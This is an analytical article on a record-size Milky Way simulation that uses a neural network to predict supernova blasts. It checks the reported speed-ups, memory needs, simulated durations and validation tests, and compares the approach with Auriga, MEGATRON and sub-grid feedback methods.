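By a rough estimate from the 2025 figures, the code ran on Aurora at about 90 petaflops over the whole step, or about 4.5 per cent of the machine's top speed, compared with 0.9 per cent on Fugaku. The estimate multiplies Aurora's 144 billion particles per second by the operations per particle, which were about 560,000 for a step on Fugaku and should be about a tenth higher with the larger tree of 2026. The true count is probably higher still, because GPUs work best with larger groups and longer lists. Some of the extra operations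 are needed only because the groups are larger, so a higher petaflop figure would not mean that the simulation ran any faster.

Comparisons with other codes need the same caution. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* reports that Frontier-E, the cosmological simulation with gas, peaked at 513 petaflops but processed only 46.6 billion particles per second. Aurora processed the Milky Way's particles three times as fast, probably with far less arithmetic per particle. The two codes use different methods for gas and solve different problems, so neither figure can be used to rank them.

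### How much memory 5.4 trillion particles need

A running simulation needs far more than the 300 terabytes for masses, positions and velocities, because it also stores temperatures, chemical elements, accelerations, the tree, and the data each node receives from other nodes.

Fugaku's memory per particle is a poor guide to the total memory needed for 5.4 trillion particles. Each Fugaku node had 32 gigabytes for two million particles, or 16,000 bytes per particle. At that rate, 5.4 trillion particles would need 86 petabytes, several times more than any of the three exascale machines has. Much of the memory on such a small node goes to the operating system, data from other nodes, and space for messages, which take a larger share when the node has few particles of its own.

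Rusty is closer to the exascale machines, since each of its nodes has 1.5 terabytes. Hirashima and colleagues put 1.2 billion particles on each node, which leaves 1,250 bytes per particle. The 193 nodes together simulated 230 billion particles, nearly as many as all of Fugaku, although gravity alone took 138 seconds per step. With the same memory per particle, 5.4 trillion particles need

5.4 × 10¹² × 1,250 bytes = 6.8 petabytes

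The table compares this with the memory of the three machines, counting both the memory attached to the CPUs and that of the GPUs.

| | Nodes | Memory per node | Total memory | Memory available per particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 9,400 | 1.0 terabytes | 9.6 petabytes | 1,800 bytes |
| Aurora | 10,600 | 1.9 terabytes | 20 petabytes | 3,800 bytes |
| JUPITER | 5,900 | 0.9 terabytes | 5.1 petabytes | 940 bytes |

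Aurora has more than enough memory for the simulation, and Frontier has enough. On JUPITER, the code would have to use a quarter less memory per particle than on Rusty. This is further evidence that the largest run was on Aurora, where it would have needed at least 3,500 nodes, a third of the machine.

Simulations by other teams suggest these numbers are realistic. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Simulating the cosmos* says that Frontier-E ran four trillion particles on about 9,000 of Frontier's nodes. Each particle therefore had at most about 2,300 bytes. The two dark matter simulations that Liu describes put 13.4 trillion particles on Aurora, which leaves no more than 1,500 bytes for each particle. Dark matter particles need less memory than gas particles because they have no temperature, chemical make-up or smoothing length. They also make up most of the Milky Way simulation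 if its proportions are the same as in 2025, so its average particle may need less than the 1,250 bytes available on Rusty.

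## Working out the speed-up and the length of time simulated

The team has published four speed-ups since July 2025. Only the smallest compares the running times of two simulations of the same galaxy.

| Speed-up | Published | What the team compared | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | July 2025 | A dwarf galaxy with and without the network | Running times of about two and eight months |
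| 10 times | November 2025 | The team's own code with and without the network | Time steps of 2,000 and 200 years |
| 113 times | November 2025 | The team's code and GIZMO | GIZMO's running time, scaled up from a much smaller simulation |
| About 20 times | November 2026 | The simulation with the network and direct calculation of the explosions | Probably time steps of 2,000 and 100 years |

### Two months instead of eight

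The factor of four comes from the dwarf galaxy simulation. The University of Tokyo's *High-resolution galaxy simulation made possible by AI* (2025) says the network cut the calculation from about eight months to about two. RIKEN shows the galaxy after 200 million years, so the comparison covers a long stretch of its history and includes all the time spent running the code.

Removing the shortest time steps gives only a fourfold speed-up because a dwarf galaxy has few supernovae, and a conventional code can lengthen its step again between explosions. For example, if a conventional run used 200-year steps for a third of the simulated time and 2,000-year steps for the rest, it would need four times as many steps as a run that always used 2,000-year steps.

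The Milky Way has about two supernovae a century, so, unlike the dwarf galaxy, it always has a young blast somewhere in its disc. If a conventional code uses the same timestep for all the particles, that one blast forces short timesteps on the whole galaxy. The network should therefore save more time in the Milky Way than it did in the dwarf.

### Ten times and twenty times

Hirashima and colleagues got the factor of 10 by running their own code without the network. In that run, the time step shrank to 200 years after a supernova. With the network it stays fixed at 2,000 years, so the simulation needs a tenth as many steps. Running time falls by the same factor only if every step takes equally long to compute and the code without the network always takes 200-year steps. The team expects the ratio to grow as a simulation continues, because a galaxy with more developed structure can force a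 conventional code to take even shorter steps.

The 2026 figure of about 20 is probably the same ratio, calculated with the conventional step of around 100 years that Kwiatkowski gives. If so, the figure rose from 10 to 20 because the team compared the method with a shorter conventional step, not because the method became twice as fast between 2025 and 2026.

A conventional step of 100 years suits particles of one solar mass. Scaling from the 2025 model suggests that the gas particles in the 2026 run have about 0.04 solar masses. If so, the 5/6 rule gives a conventional step of about seven years and a speed-up of nearly 300. So either the speed-up of 20 is an understatement or the gas particles are heavier than 0.04 solar masses.

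The factor of 20 may also be too high. The team calculated that 2,000 years is a safe step for particles of four solar masses at the network's density threshold. The 5/6 rule gives a conventional step of about 320 years for the same particles, so the gain is only about a factor of six. The ratio is the same for lighter particles, because both steps shorten by the same factor. A larger gain would require longer steps than the rule allows in gas just below the threshold. This estimate is rough because the 100-year step behind it is itself an order-of-magnitude estimate.

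### Rebuilding the factor of 113

For the comparison with another code, Hirashima and colleagues had no running times from the leading simulations of isolated galaxies. They used a graph that Philip Hopkins and colleagues published in 2018, which shows how fast GIZMO simulated a galaxy about as massive as the Milky Way with 150 million particles. Covering two billion years took 50,000 CPU hours, and GIZMO got no faster beyond 2,000 CPUs. The shortest possible running time was therefore

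50,000 / 2,000 = 25 hours for two billion years

or 0.0125 hours (45 seconds) for each million years.

The 2025 Milky Way has 2,000 times as many particles. The team assumed that the work in each step grows in proportion to the number of particles N, and that the number of steps grows as N^(1/3). Together these make the running time grow as N^(4/3):

(300 billion / 150 million)^(4/3) × 0.0125 hours = 315 hours

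The team's own code needs 500 steps of 2,000 years for a million years. At 20 seconds each, that is 10,000 seconds, or 2.78 hours, and

315 / 2.78 = 113

The 315 hours is an extrapolation from a GIZMO test with only one two-thousandth as many particles. Any error in the starting figure changes the speed-up in proportion. If the true value were 0.025 hours instead of 0.0125, the speed-up would be 226. The test also followed a galaxy forming in an expanding universe, which is a different problem from simulating an isolated disc.

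The result depends even more on the exponent. An exponent of 1/3 leaves out the hotter gas around each explosion. With the team's own exponent of 5/6, the speed-up rises to about 5,000.

Assuming that GIZMO stays on 2,000 CPUs even with 2,000 times as many particles has the opposite effect. That limit was measured with 150 million particles and may not hold for 300 billion, since each processor would have far more to do between exchanges of data. GIZMO would also need more nodes just to store the galaxy. On the Rusty cluster, 2,000 cores come with about 31 terabytes of memory, while 300 billion particles need about 375 terabytes at the 1,250 bytes per particle available there.

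The next table shows how much these choices matter. Two rows are based on the assumption that the number of useful CPUs grows as the square root of N, which would give GIZMO about 89,000. This growth rate is illustrative rather than measured.

| Number of steps grows as | CPUs GIZMO can use | Hours per million years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 2,000 | 25 | 9 |
| N^(1/3), the team's assumption | 2,000 | 315 | 113 |
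| N^(5/6) | 2,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| N^(1/3) | 89,000 | 7 | 2.5 |
| N^(5/6) | 89,000 | 315 | 113 |

The last row gives the team's answer again because the extra steps and the extra processors cancel exactly. So 113 is a reasonable middle estimate, but the method is far too imprecise to justify three digits. Accounting for the tree calculation alone, where the number of operations grows as N log N, would raise the estimate to about 160.

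The network accounts for only part of the 113-fold speed-up. Without it, the team's code would advance in steps of 200 years. If each step still took 20 seconds on Fugaku, simulating a million years would take about 28 hours. By this reckoning, the network makes the simulation 10 times as fast, and the other factor of 11 comes from differences between the two codes and the machines they use.

The team used more than seven million cores, about 3,600 times as many as in the estimate for GIZMO. Simulating a million years would take some 20 million core-hours on Fugaku, compared with 630,000 for GIZMO under the team's assumptions. The factor of 113 is therefore a reduction in waiting time, and achieving it takes about 30 times as much computing. With the 5/6 power, GIZMO would need 28 million core-hours and would no longer use less computing than the Fugaku run.

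### How long a billion years would take

The team wants to follow the galaxy for a billion years. With the 2025 version, that would take

10⁹ years / 2,000 years = 500,000 steps

500,000 × 20 seconds = 10 million seconds

or about 115 days on nearly all of Fugaku. RIKEN's *The simulated Milky Way* (2025) compares this with 36 years for a conventional code, which is the 315 hours multiplied by 1,000. Hirashima's slides for a RIKEN seminar round the 115 days down to three months.

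Hirashima and colleagues aimed for about 10 seconds per step, which would let them simulate a billion years in about 60 days, a time they call reasonable for a single simulation. They measured 20 seconds per step, at the very start of the galaxy's evolution. Dividing the work evenly among the nodes may become harder as gas gathers into dense clouds. If each step had to cover only 500 years, as the team's rule suggests for particles of 0.75 solar masses, the 115 days needed for a billion years at 20 seconds per step would become about 460.

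Even 115 days is a long time to use a national supercomputer that many research groups share. The team used almost all of Fugaku for a performance measurement, which needs only a few steps.

For 2026, the speed that AstroArts reports for Aurora means 37.5 seconds per step. If each step still covers 2,000 years, a million years takes 5.2 hours and a billion years takes

500,000 × 37.5 seconds = 18.75 million seconds

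or about 217 days. The larger simulation would therefore take almost twice as long as the 2025 one, despite the faster machine, because it has 18 times as many particles. At the same speed, Aurora could take the 300-billion-particle galaxy through a billion years in about 12 days. The real time would probably be somewhat longer, since fewer particles per node leave more of each step for communication. For studying how the Milky Way changes, a long run of the smaller model may be more useful than a short run of the larger one.

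| | 2025 version, Fugaku | 2026 version, Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 300 billion | 5.4 trillion |
| Time per step | 20 seconds | 37.5 seconds |
| Time for a million years | 2.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Time for one orbit at the Sun's distance (220 million years) | 25 days | 48 days |
| Time for a billion years | 115 days | 217 days |

The Aurora times are estimates from its reported speed. All the times below the second row assume that every step covers 2,000 years and takes the same amount of computing time.

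### How much time the largest runs covered

The speed of a simulation is separate from the length of time it has simulated. The 300-billion-particle run simulated 10,000 years, which took only about 100 seconds of computing. When it announced the run, RIKEN wrote that simulating a million years "only took 2.78 hours", but this figure was extrapolated by multiplying the time for one step by 500.

A galaxy changes very little in 10,000 years. The Sun moves about 2.3 parsecs, roughly one part in 20,000 of its orbit. About 200 stars should explode, but the run was too short for any of the AI model's predictions to be returned to the simulation. The paper by Hirashima and colleagues does not contradict this, since it gives no duration for the largest run and does not report inserting a prediction into it. If the paper's pictures of gas discs made with the new method include any returned predictions,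 they must come from smaller, longer simulations.

This gap hardly affects the measured speed. Once predictions began to return, the main nodes would have to replace the gas near about 40 supernovae in each step. At the density of the training clouds, that is 12 million particles, or 0.004 per cent of the total. The gap does matter for the physics, because none of the explosions the network predicted ever affected the full-size galaxy. Closing it would not have taken much longer, because 50 steps on Fugaku take about 17 minutes.

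Gough and Kwiatkowski do not say how much time the 2026 run covered, so it is uncertain whether any predictions returned in the simulation of 5.4 trillion particles. On Aurora, the first would be due after about 31 minutes. Kwiatkowski writes that the simulated galaxy forms stars at a rate close to the estimate for the real Milky Way. This doesn't show that any predictions returned, because the rate could come from a smaller run, and even a short run at full size would form enough stars to measure the rate.

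Kwiatkowski says the next step is to simulate the whole formation of a galaxy like the Milky Way. At 37.5 seconds for every 2,000 years, simulating 13 billion years would take nearly eight years on Aurora, so the team would have to use fewer particles or a much faster machine.

The simulations known to have run long enough for predictions to return are much smaller:

| Simulation | Time simulated | Multiple of the 100,000-year wait |
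|---|---|---|
| Dwarf galaxy, July 2025 | At least 200 million years | 2,000 |
| Milky Way with 3.4 billion particles | 67 million years | 670 |
| Milky Way with 300 billion particles, November 2025 | 10,000 years | 0.1 |
| Milky Way with 5.4 trillion particles, November 2026 | Not reported | Unknown |

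## Checking the simulated galaxy against other simulations and the real one

The best evidence that the method produces the right galaxy comes from a dwarf galaxy that Hirashima and colleagues simulated twice, once with the network and once by calculating every explosion directly. They reported the comparison in *ASURA-FDPS-ML*, published in the *Astrophysical Journal* in 2025. In their 2025 Milky Way paper, they describe discs made with the network as indistinguishable from those from conventional simulations, but the figure they cite shows only discs made with the network, and for the measurements they refer back to the dwarf galaxy.

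### One dwarf galaxy, run twice

The dwarf has a total mass of 20 billion Suns, about a sixtieth of the Milky Way model's, and nearly all of it is dark matter. It has 40 million solar masses of gas, represented by ten million particles of four solar masses each, and 20 million solar masses of stars. Heavy elements are a tenth as common as in the Sun.

A model galaxy that starts with a smooth gas disc tends to produce an unrealistic burst of new stars, because no explosions have stirred the gas yet. Astronomers usually run such a model for hundreds of millions of years and discard the early results. The team saved that computing time by starting from a galaxy that Ulrich Steinwandel and Jared Goldberg had run for 500 million years with a different code, so the gas already had bubbles and dense clumps. But the team left out the earlier run's young massive stars and used different cooling rules,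 so both of its simulations still began with a burst, which lasted about 80 million years.

The team's measurements cover between 200 and 500 million years.

| Measurement | Direct calculation | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Star formation | Slightly more in the early stages | Slightly more in the late stages; total within a few per cent |
| Gas density and temperature | Hot thin gas, warm gas, cold dense gas | The same three, with a wider spread between them |
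| Mass and energy of the outflow | Most of the mass is cool, most of the energy is in hot gas | Similar, at heights of both 1,000 and 10,000 pc |
| Mean outflow speed at 10,000 pc | 100 km/s | 77 km/s |
| Outflow momentum at 10,000 pc (thousandths of a solar mass × kiloparsec per year) | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Gas density where stars explode (hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre) | Two peaks, near 0.001 and 1,000 | One prominent peak, near 0.001 |

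The star formation rates in the two discs differ no more than they would between two conventional runs of the same galaxy. The code draws the masses of new stars at random, and a slightly heavier star explodes sooner, changing which clouds survive. The bubbles in the two discs therefore look alike but are in different places, so only averages can test the method.

To compare the gas that leaves the disc, the team used the mass loading factor:

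η = (mass flowing out per year) / (mass of new stars per year)

A galaxy that expels three solar masses of gas for every solar mass of stars it forms has a mass loading (η) of 3. Energy loading is the outflow's energy divided by the energy of the supernovae. In both runs, mass loading was sometimes as much as ten times lower at 10,000 parsecs than at 1,000, while energy loading fell by only about half. Cool gas makes up most of the outflow's mass, and much of it falls back before reaching 10,000 parsecs. The hot gas carries most of the energy and continues upwards.

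To compare density and temperature, the team averaged 15 snapshots spread over 300 million years. The network run had extra gas at intermediate temperatures, but the mass of that gas was negligible.

### Where the two runs disagree

Hirashima told RIKEN that the run with AI reproduced both star formation and galaxy outflows. That claim is weakest for the outflow's momentum. The team writes that the momentum at 10,000 parsecs was roughly half that of the direct run, but the values in its table give 69 per cent. Most of the shortfall comes from the outflow's speed, which was 77 per cent of the direct run's, while its mass was 90 per cent.

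Hirashima and colleagues suggest that this could be a sampling effect, because each snapshot had only about 200 gas particles that high above the disc, compared with 200,000 at 1,000 parsecs. The random error in a count of 200 is about 7 per cent, and averaging many snapshots should reduce it. Supernovae come in bursts, though, and one strong burst could raise the average for a whole run. A real error is at least as likely, because momentum was the quantity the network predicted least well in the tests on single explosions.

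The densities around exploding stars disagree more. Many stars in the direct run exploded in gas with about 1,000 atoms per cubic centimetre, but few did in the run with the network. The team attributes this to an error in the direct run. By a standard estimate, a blast in gas that dense starts to lose its heat rapidly once it has swept up about 280 solar masses. The direct run spreads the energy over 100 particles of four solar masses each, or 400 solar masses in total, so it misses the stage in which the blast pushes the surrounding gas most. The cloud survives, and the next star also explodes in dense gas. The network was trained on explosions simulated with particles of one solar mass, which resolve that stage better, so its first blast opens a bubble and later stars explode inside it.

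This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the test. The direct run is not a reliable standard for judging the network if it is wrong in dense gas, the only place where the code uses the network. And if the galaxy forms nearly the same number of stars whether or not explosions in dense clouds work properly, the agreement in star formation is weak evidence that the network predicts those explosions well.

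The comparison also could not expose errors common to both runs. At 1,000 parsecs, the hot wind in both runs moves at about the speed of sound or slightly faster, while in other groups' simulations it moves slightly slower than sound. The team attributes the difference to the rules for heating and cooling, which its two runs share. The average star formation and outflow rates were close to those in Steinwandel and Goldberg's simulation, a useful check on the rest of the code.

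### From a dwarf to the Milky Way

A supernova blast 30 parsecs across depends on the surrounding gas and hardly at all on the size of the galaxy, so part of the dwarf galaxy test applies directly to the Milky Way. The test shows that the code can return thousands of predictions to a running simulation without disrupting it. The dwarf galaxy also has gas at almost every density that matters in the Milky Way.

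The difference in heavy elements is more serious. These elements radiate heat efficiently, and their share of the gas is about ten times higher in the Milky Way than in the dwarf. A standard formula makes a blast's final momentum proportional to Z^(−0.14), where Z is that share, so a tenfold increase lowers the momentum by 28 per cent. The network's input does not include Z, so it can be accurate for only one chemical make-up at a time, and the team would need to retrain it on clouds like the Milky Way's. In their 2025 paper, Hirashima and colleagues describe the training clouds as imitating star-forming regions in galaxies like ours but don't give their heavy-element content.

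The Milky Way also has stronger gravity than the dwarf. The speed needed to escape a halo grows roughly as the cube root of its mass, so it is about four times as high in the Milky Way as in the dwarf. Gas moving fast enough to escape the dwarf would fall back in the Milky Way, where it can affect later star formation. An error in outflow speed would change when and where that gas lands.

The dwarf galaxy's heavier gas particles also make the 2,000-year step safer, and its pending predictions overlap less often. So the dwarf simulation is good evidence for the procedure, but it doesn't show much about how accurate the procedure is in a crowded disc with particles of less than one solar mass.

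One Milky Way run covers 67 million years, but it has only 3.4 billion particles. If its proportions match those of the 2025 model, each gas particle has a mass of about 66 Suns. A cube at the training density would then contain about 3,300 particles for a grid of 262,144 cells, which is too few to show the detail the network was trained to predict.

### A star formation rate close to the real one

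The reported check of the 2026 simulation against observations is its star formation rate. Kwiatkowski writes that this rate is close to the real Milky Way's, which is estimated at about two solar masses a year.

How much this means depends on what the team put in. It chose the amount of gas, and it also chose how quickly dense gas turns into stars. If the 2026 code uses the dwarf-galaxy version's rule of two per cent every 2.3 million years, a rate of two solar masses a year requires

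2 × 2.3 million / 0.02 = 230 million solar masses

of gas cold and dense enough to form stars. That is about two per cent of the 12 billion solar masses in the 2025 model. If a tenth of the gas were in that state, the rate would be about 10 solar masses a year. So the match is a real result, since the calculation has to keep nearly all the gas too warm or too thin.

The match in star formation rate is meaningful only if the run was long enough. A star needs at least about three million years to explode, so in a shorter run the new stars' own supernovae could not have limited the rate. The 2025 simulated Milky Way also started with a smooth gas disc, which leads to an artificial burst of star formation. As such a disc forms its first clouds, the star formation rate climbs from near zero and can pass through two solar masses a year on the way up. The match would be much more convincing after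 a run of 100 million years, which would take about three weeks of computing at the speed estimated for Aurora.

Other similarities to the Milky Way come from the starting model, or partly from it:

| Property | Source |
|---|---|
| Total mass, rotation speed, shape of the dark matter halo | Starting model |
| Mass of gas and stars | Starting model |
| Thickness of the disc | Starting model; a long run tests whether the disc stays thin |
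| Star formation rate | Calculated, but dependent on the chosen gas mass and efficiency |
| Spiral arms | Calculated, but dependent on the chosen masses of disc and halo |
| Bubbles, clouds, mix of hot and cold gas, outflows | Calculated |

A single star formation rate for the whole galaxy tests the features in the last row only indirectly.

### What the simulation leaves out

The code calculates gravity, gas pressure, heating and cooling, star formation, and supernovae and the elements they release. The next table lists the main features missing from the dwarf-galaxy and 2025 versions. Gough and Kwiatkowski do not say whether the 2026 version adds any of them.

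| Omitted | What it does in a real galaxy |
|---|---|
| Radiation from young stars | Heats and disperses the birth cloud before the first explosion |
| Magnetic fields | Resist compression of the gas and help support the disc |
| Cosmic rays (fast particles, mostly from supernova remnants) | Add pressure and can push cool gas out of the disc |
| Infall and satellite galaxies | Bring in fresh gas and disturb the disc |
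| Central black hole | Can heat gas near the centre and drive it outwards |

Gas falling into the galaxy matters least in a short simulation. The galaxy turns two solar masses of gas into stars each year, so in a billion years it uses a sixth of its 12 billion solar masses of gas, and dying stars return some of that.

Radiation from young stars matters from the beginning, and including it could greatly reduce how often the code uses the network. Hirashima and colleagues note that in dwarf-galaxy simulations with this radiation, supernovae occur mostly in gas below 0.1 atoms per cubic centimetre, while their code uses the network only above 1 atom per cubic centimetre. They also attribute the many explosions at 1,000 atoms per cubic centimetre in the direct run to the lack of this early heating.

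Short timesteps would still be needed, because gas heated by starlight inside a dense cloud can warm and cool very quickly. The team suggests a second surrogate model for this gas. Starlight also spreads star formation out, so supernovae cluster less and drive weaker outflows. If the simulation matches the Milky Way's star formation rate without this effect, some other part of the model may be compensating for its absence.

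### Calculating every explosion in a smaller galaxy

Other groups accept a smaller galaxy, coarser gas or an earlier period in exchange for physics that the 5.4-trillion-particle run leaves out.

*Imladris* (2026) presents a detailed model for simulating galaxies with individual stars. The strongest argument for calculating every explosion directly is that the code applies the same equations everywhere, so it needs no new training examples to handle a blast that runs into an older bubble or a cloud with unusual chemistry. Researchers can also add starlight from each massive star and see how it changes the explosions that follow, whereas a surrogate model would need new training data for each addition. The amount of computation limits this approach to small galaxies or short periods. A dwarf galaxy has no strong spiral arms and loses gas easily, so simulating one cannot show how supernovae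 shape a disc like the Milky Way's.

Comparing simulations can show how fine a resolution they need. In slides for a 2024 conference in Vienna, Matthew Smith points out that a star particle much heavier than 100 solar masses puts several future explosions in one place. A simulation with such particles forms stars in exaggerated bursts and overestimates the mass and energy of its outflows. Setting off the explosions one at a time doesn't help, because the stars are still grouped in the same particle.

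Smith's argument supports the team's criticism of coarse simulations, but it also implies a limit to the benefit of lighter star particles. Once a particle contains at most one explosion, making it lighter improves the simulated gas around the explosion far more than it improves the clustering.

### Coarser gas and a longer history

The Auriga project uses sub-grid models to simulate galaxies of about the Milky Way's mass from the early universe to the present. Its main set has 40 galaxies. In the newer Auriga Superstars version, each gas cell that forms stars produces many star particles instead of one. *The inner galaxy as a window on its early assembly* (2026) gives the mass of each particle as about 800 solar masses. This method makes the orbits of stars much smoother but doesn't improve the resolution of the gas, which is nearly the opposite of what the Milky Way team needs.

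Auriga includes magnetic fields, black holes, several kinds of dying stars, infalling gas and collisions with smaller galaxies. Bars, spiral arms and similar structures can develop over billions of years and respond to passing satellites, so a simulation of an isolated disc captures them only partly. The project can also compare galaxies with one another, as in *The diverse nature of spiral arms in the Auriga Superstars* (2026), whereas a single simulated Milky Way, however detailed, cannot show whether its arms are typical. Auriga is therefore a strong competitor on the structure of the spiral arms, which RIKEN lists among the Milky Way team's aims.

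Auriga's supernovae are much cruder, and each star particle contains about eight future explosions. *The Milky Way's Missing In-Situ Halo* (2026) notes that Auriga applies their effect at the moment the stars form and leaves out early radiation, while the FIRE-2 project includes that radiation and spreads the supernovae over time. Auriga also lets gas form stars at a density of only 0.13 atoms per cubic centimetre, so it cannot model what happens inside individual clouds.

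*The Entangled Feedback Impacts of Supernovae* (2025) gives direct evidence of this limit. It compares a highly resolved dwarf galaxy with a version that has particles of about 200 solar masses and a sub-grid model. Researchers could not tell from the coarse version whether a particular supernova drove gas out or suppressed star formation. They can adjust a sub-grid model to give the right total, but they cannot then use it to find out which explosions were responsible.

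### Starting from the first stars

*MEGATRON* (Katz, Rey and colleagues, 2026) simulates the formation of galaxies that will reach the Milky Way's mass. It starts before they have any heavy elements and follows them from the first stars to the period about ten billion years ago when galaxies formed stars fastest. Its finest detail is on the scale of parsecs. The code calculates how starlight travels through the gas and changes its chemistry, which is what the Milky Way team's simulation most clearly lacks.

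This gives MEGATRON its greatest advantage, because telescopes measure light. The researchers produced more than 175,000 simulated spectra (the brightness of a galaxy at each wavelength) and found that the spectra reproduce much of the variety in the James Webb Space Telescope's observations of early galaxies. They list the absence of black holes and the limits of their stellar models as weaknesses. Lerner (2026) reports in *New simulation projects what the Milky Way looked like at 'cosmic dawn'* that the simulations took three years to run. They stop long before the present-day disc forms.

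| | Period and galaxy | Detail | Radiation from young stars | Magnetic fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way team, 2025 version | Present-day Milky Way, already formed | 0.75 solar masses per star particle | No | No |
| Steinwandel and colleagues, 2024 | Smaller galaxy, already formed | 4 solar masses per star particle | Yes | No |
| Auriga Superstars | Milky Way-mass galaxies, early universe to present | About 800 solar masses per star particle | No | Yes |
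| MEGATRON | Forerunners of such galaxies, up to ten billion years ago | Parsec scale | Yes | Not stated |

The Milky Way team's method has a clear advantage for studying how individual explosions affect a full-sized disc over tens of millions of years. However, the team has not yet simulated its galaxy's formation, while Auriga and MEGATRON already have results on the galaxy's history.

### Could a formula do the network's job?

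Hirashima and colleagues state in their 2025 paper that no analytical sub-grid method can reproduce the complex shapes their network predicts. This is true of formulas that use only the average density around a star, because they always produce a sphere.

The claim goes too far if it covers every possible formula. A programmer could divide the sky around a star into many directions and apply the Sedov solution to each. The shell would travel only 63 per cent as far where the gas is ten times denser, so it would be lopsided. This method would miss gas that flows sideways around an obstacle, so the network might well be better, but that would need to be measured.

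Many sub-grid methods also leave the shape to the main simulation. They give the nearest gas an outward push, and the gas then moves around obstacles by itself. *Modeling supernova feedback in galaxy formation simulations with energy-conserving momentum injection* (2026) is a recent example of work on such methods. The difficulty at fine resolution is the speed. The push cannot contain more energy than the supernova releases, so 100 particles of one solar mass can receive a speed of at most

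√(2E/M) = √(2 × 10⁴⁴ J / 2 × 10³² kg) = 1,000 kilometres per second

Simulating gas that moves this fast requires timesteps of about 100 years, which the team set out to avoid. To keep 2,000-year steps, a formula has to spread the push over thousands of solar masses of gas and predict where that gas goes. This is a better argument for the network than the shapes themselves, because the network predicts the result in detail after the gas has slowed down, while a sub-grid method that only pushes the nearest particles does not.

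The team has not shown that the detail added by the network changes the galaxy. It compared the network's single explosions only with coarser direct simulations, and its dwarf galaxy test had no third run with a good sub-grid model, although one was available. In 2022, Jessica Hislop and colleagues had simulated a similar dwarf in which supernovae heated thin gas and gave dense gas a calculated push. The team's method is almost the same, but it uses the network in dense gas instead of a formula. If a run like Hislop's gave the same star formation and outflows in the team's code, the network would be unnecessary for predicting them.

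### Tests that would settle more

The most useful test is to simulate a patch of the Milky Way's disc twice, once with the AI model and once by calculating the supernovae directly. If the galaxy's two supernovae per century are spread evenly over a disc with a radius of 10,000 parsecs, a square patch 1,000 parsecs on a side has about 64 in a million years. A five-million-year run would include about 320, and the AI model's first predictions would return after 100,000 years. Near the Sun, such a patch has roughly ten million solar masses of gas, or 13 million particles of 0.75 solar masses. The dwarf galaxy simulation had ten million gas particles and ran for far longer, so the team could run the direct version of this test.

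The patch should start with gas that earlier explosions have stirred and that has the Milky Way's share of heavy elements. It should include at least one young star cluster, because the wait for predictions is most likely to cause errors where explosions are closely spaced. The team should also repeat both versions with different random numbers, because otherwise nobody can tell a 10 per cent error from the normal differences between two runs. Five million years is enough to compare the clouds, the bubbles and the number of new stars. A test of the outflow has to run several times as long, because gas moving at 100 kilometres per second needs ten million years to rise 1,000 parsecs.

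A third version of the patch, with a sub-grid formula instead of the network and the same 2,000-year steps, would show whether the network's detail matters. A fourth, with 500-year steps, would test whether 2,000-year steps are short enough for such light particles.

The team could resolve the disagreement in dense gas by repeating part of the dwarf test with particles of one solar mass. With four times as many particles and about three times as many steps, the test would need roughly 13 times as much computation, so it would have to cover a shorter period. If the peak at 1,000 atoms per cubic centimetre disappeared from the direct run too, the team's explanation would be right.

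The comparison with the real galaxy should use properties that nobody set at the start, such as the range of bubble sizes, the share of gas at each temperature and how high the gas rises above the disc. Other spiral galaxies would help, because astronomers can see them face-on. The 2026 paper includes a Webb image of the galaxy NGC 628 to illustrate bubbles in a disc, as Gough shows. Counting the bubbles in that image and in a simulated disc, using the same criteria, would test the simulated explosions much more directly than the star formation rate does.
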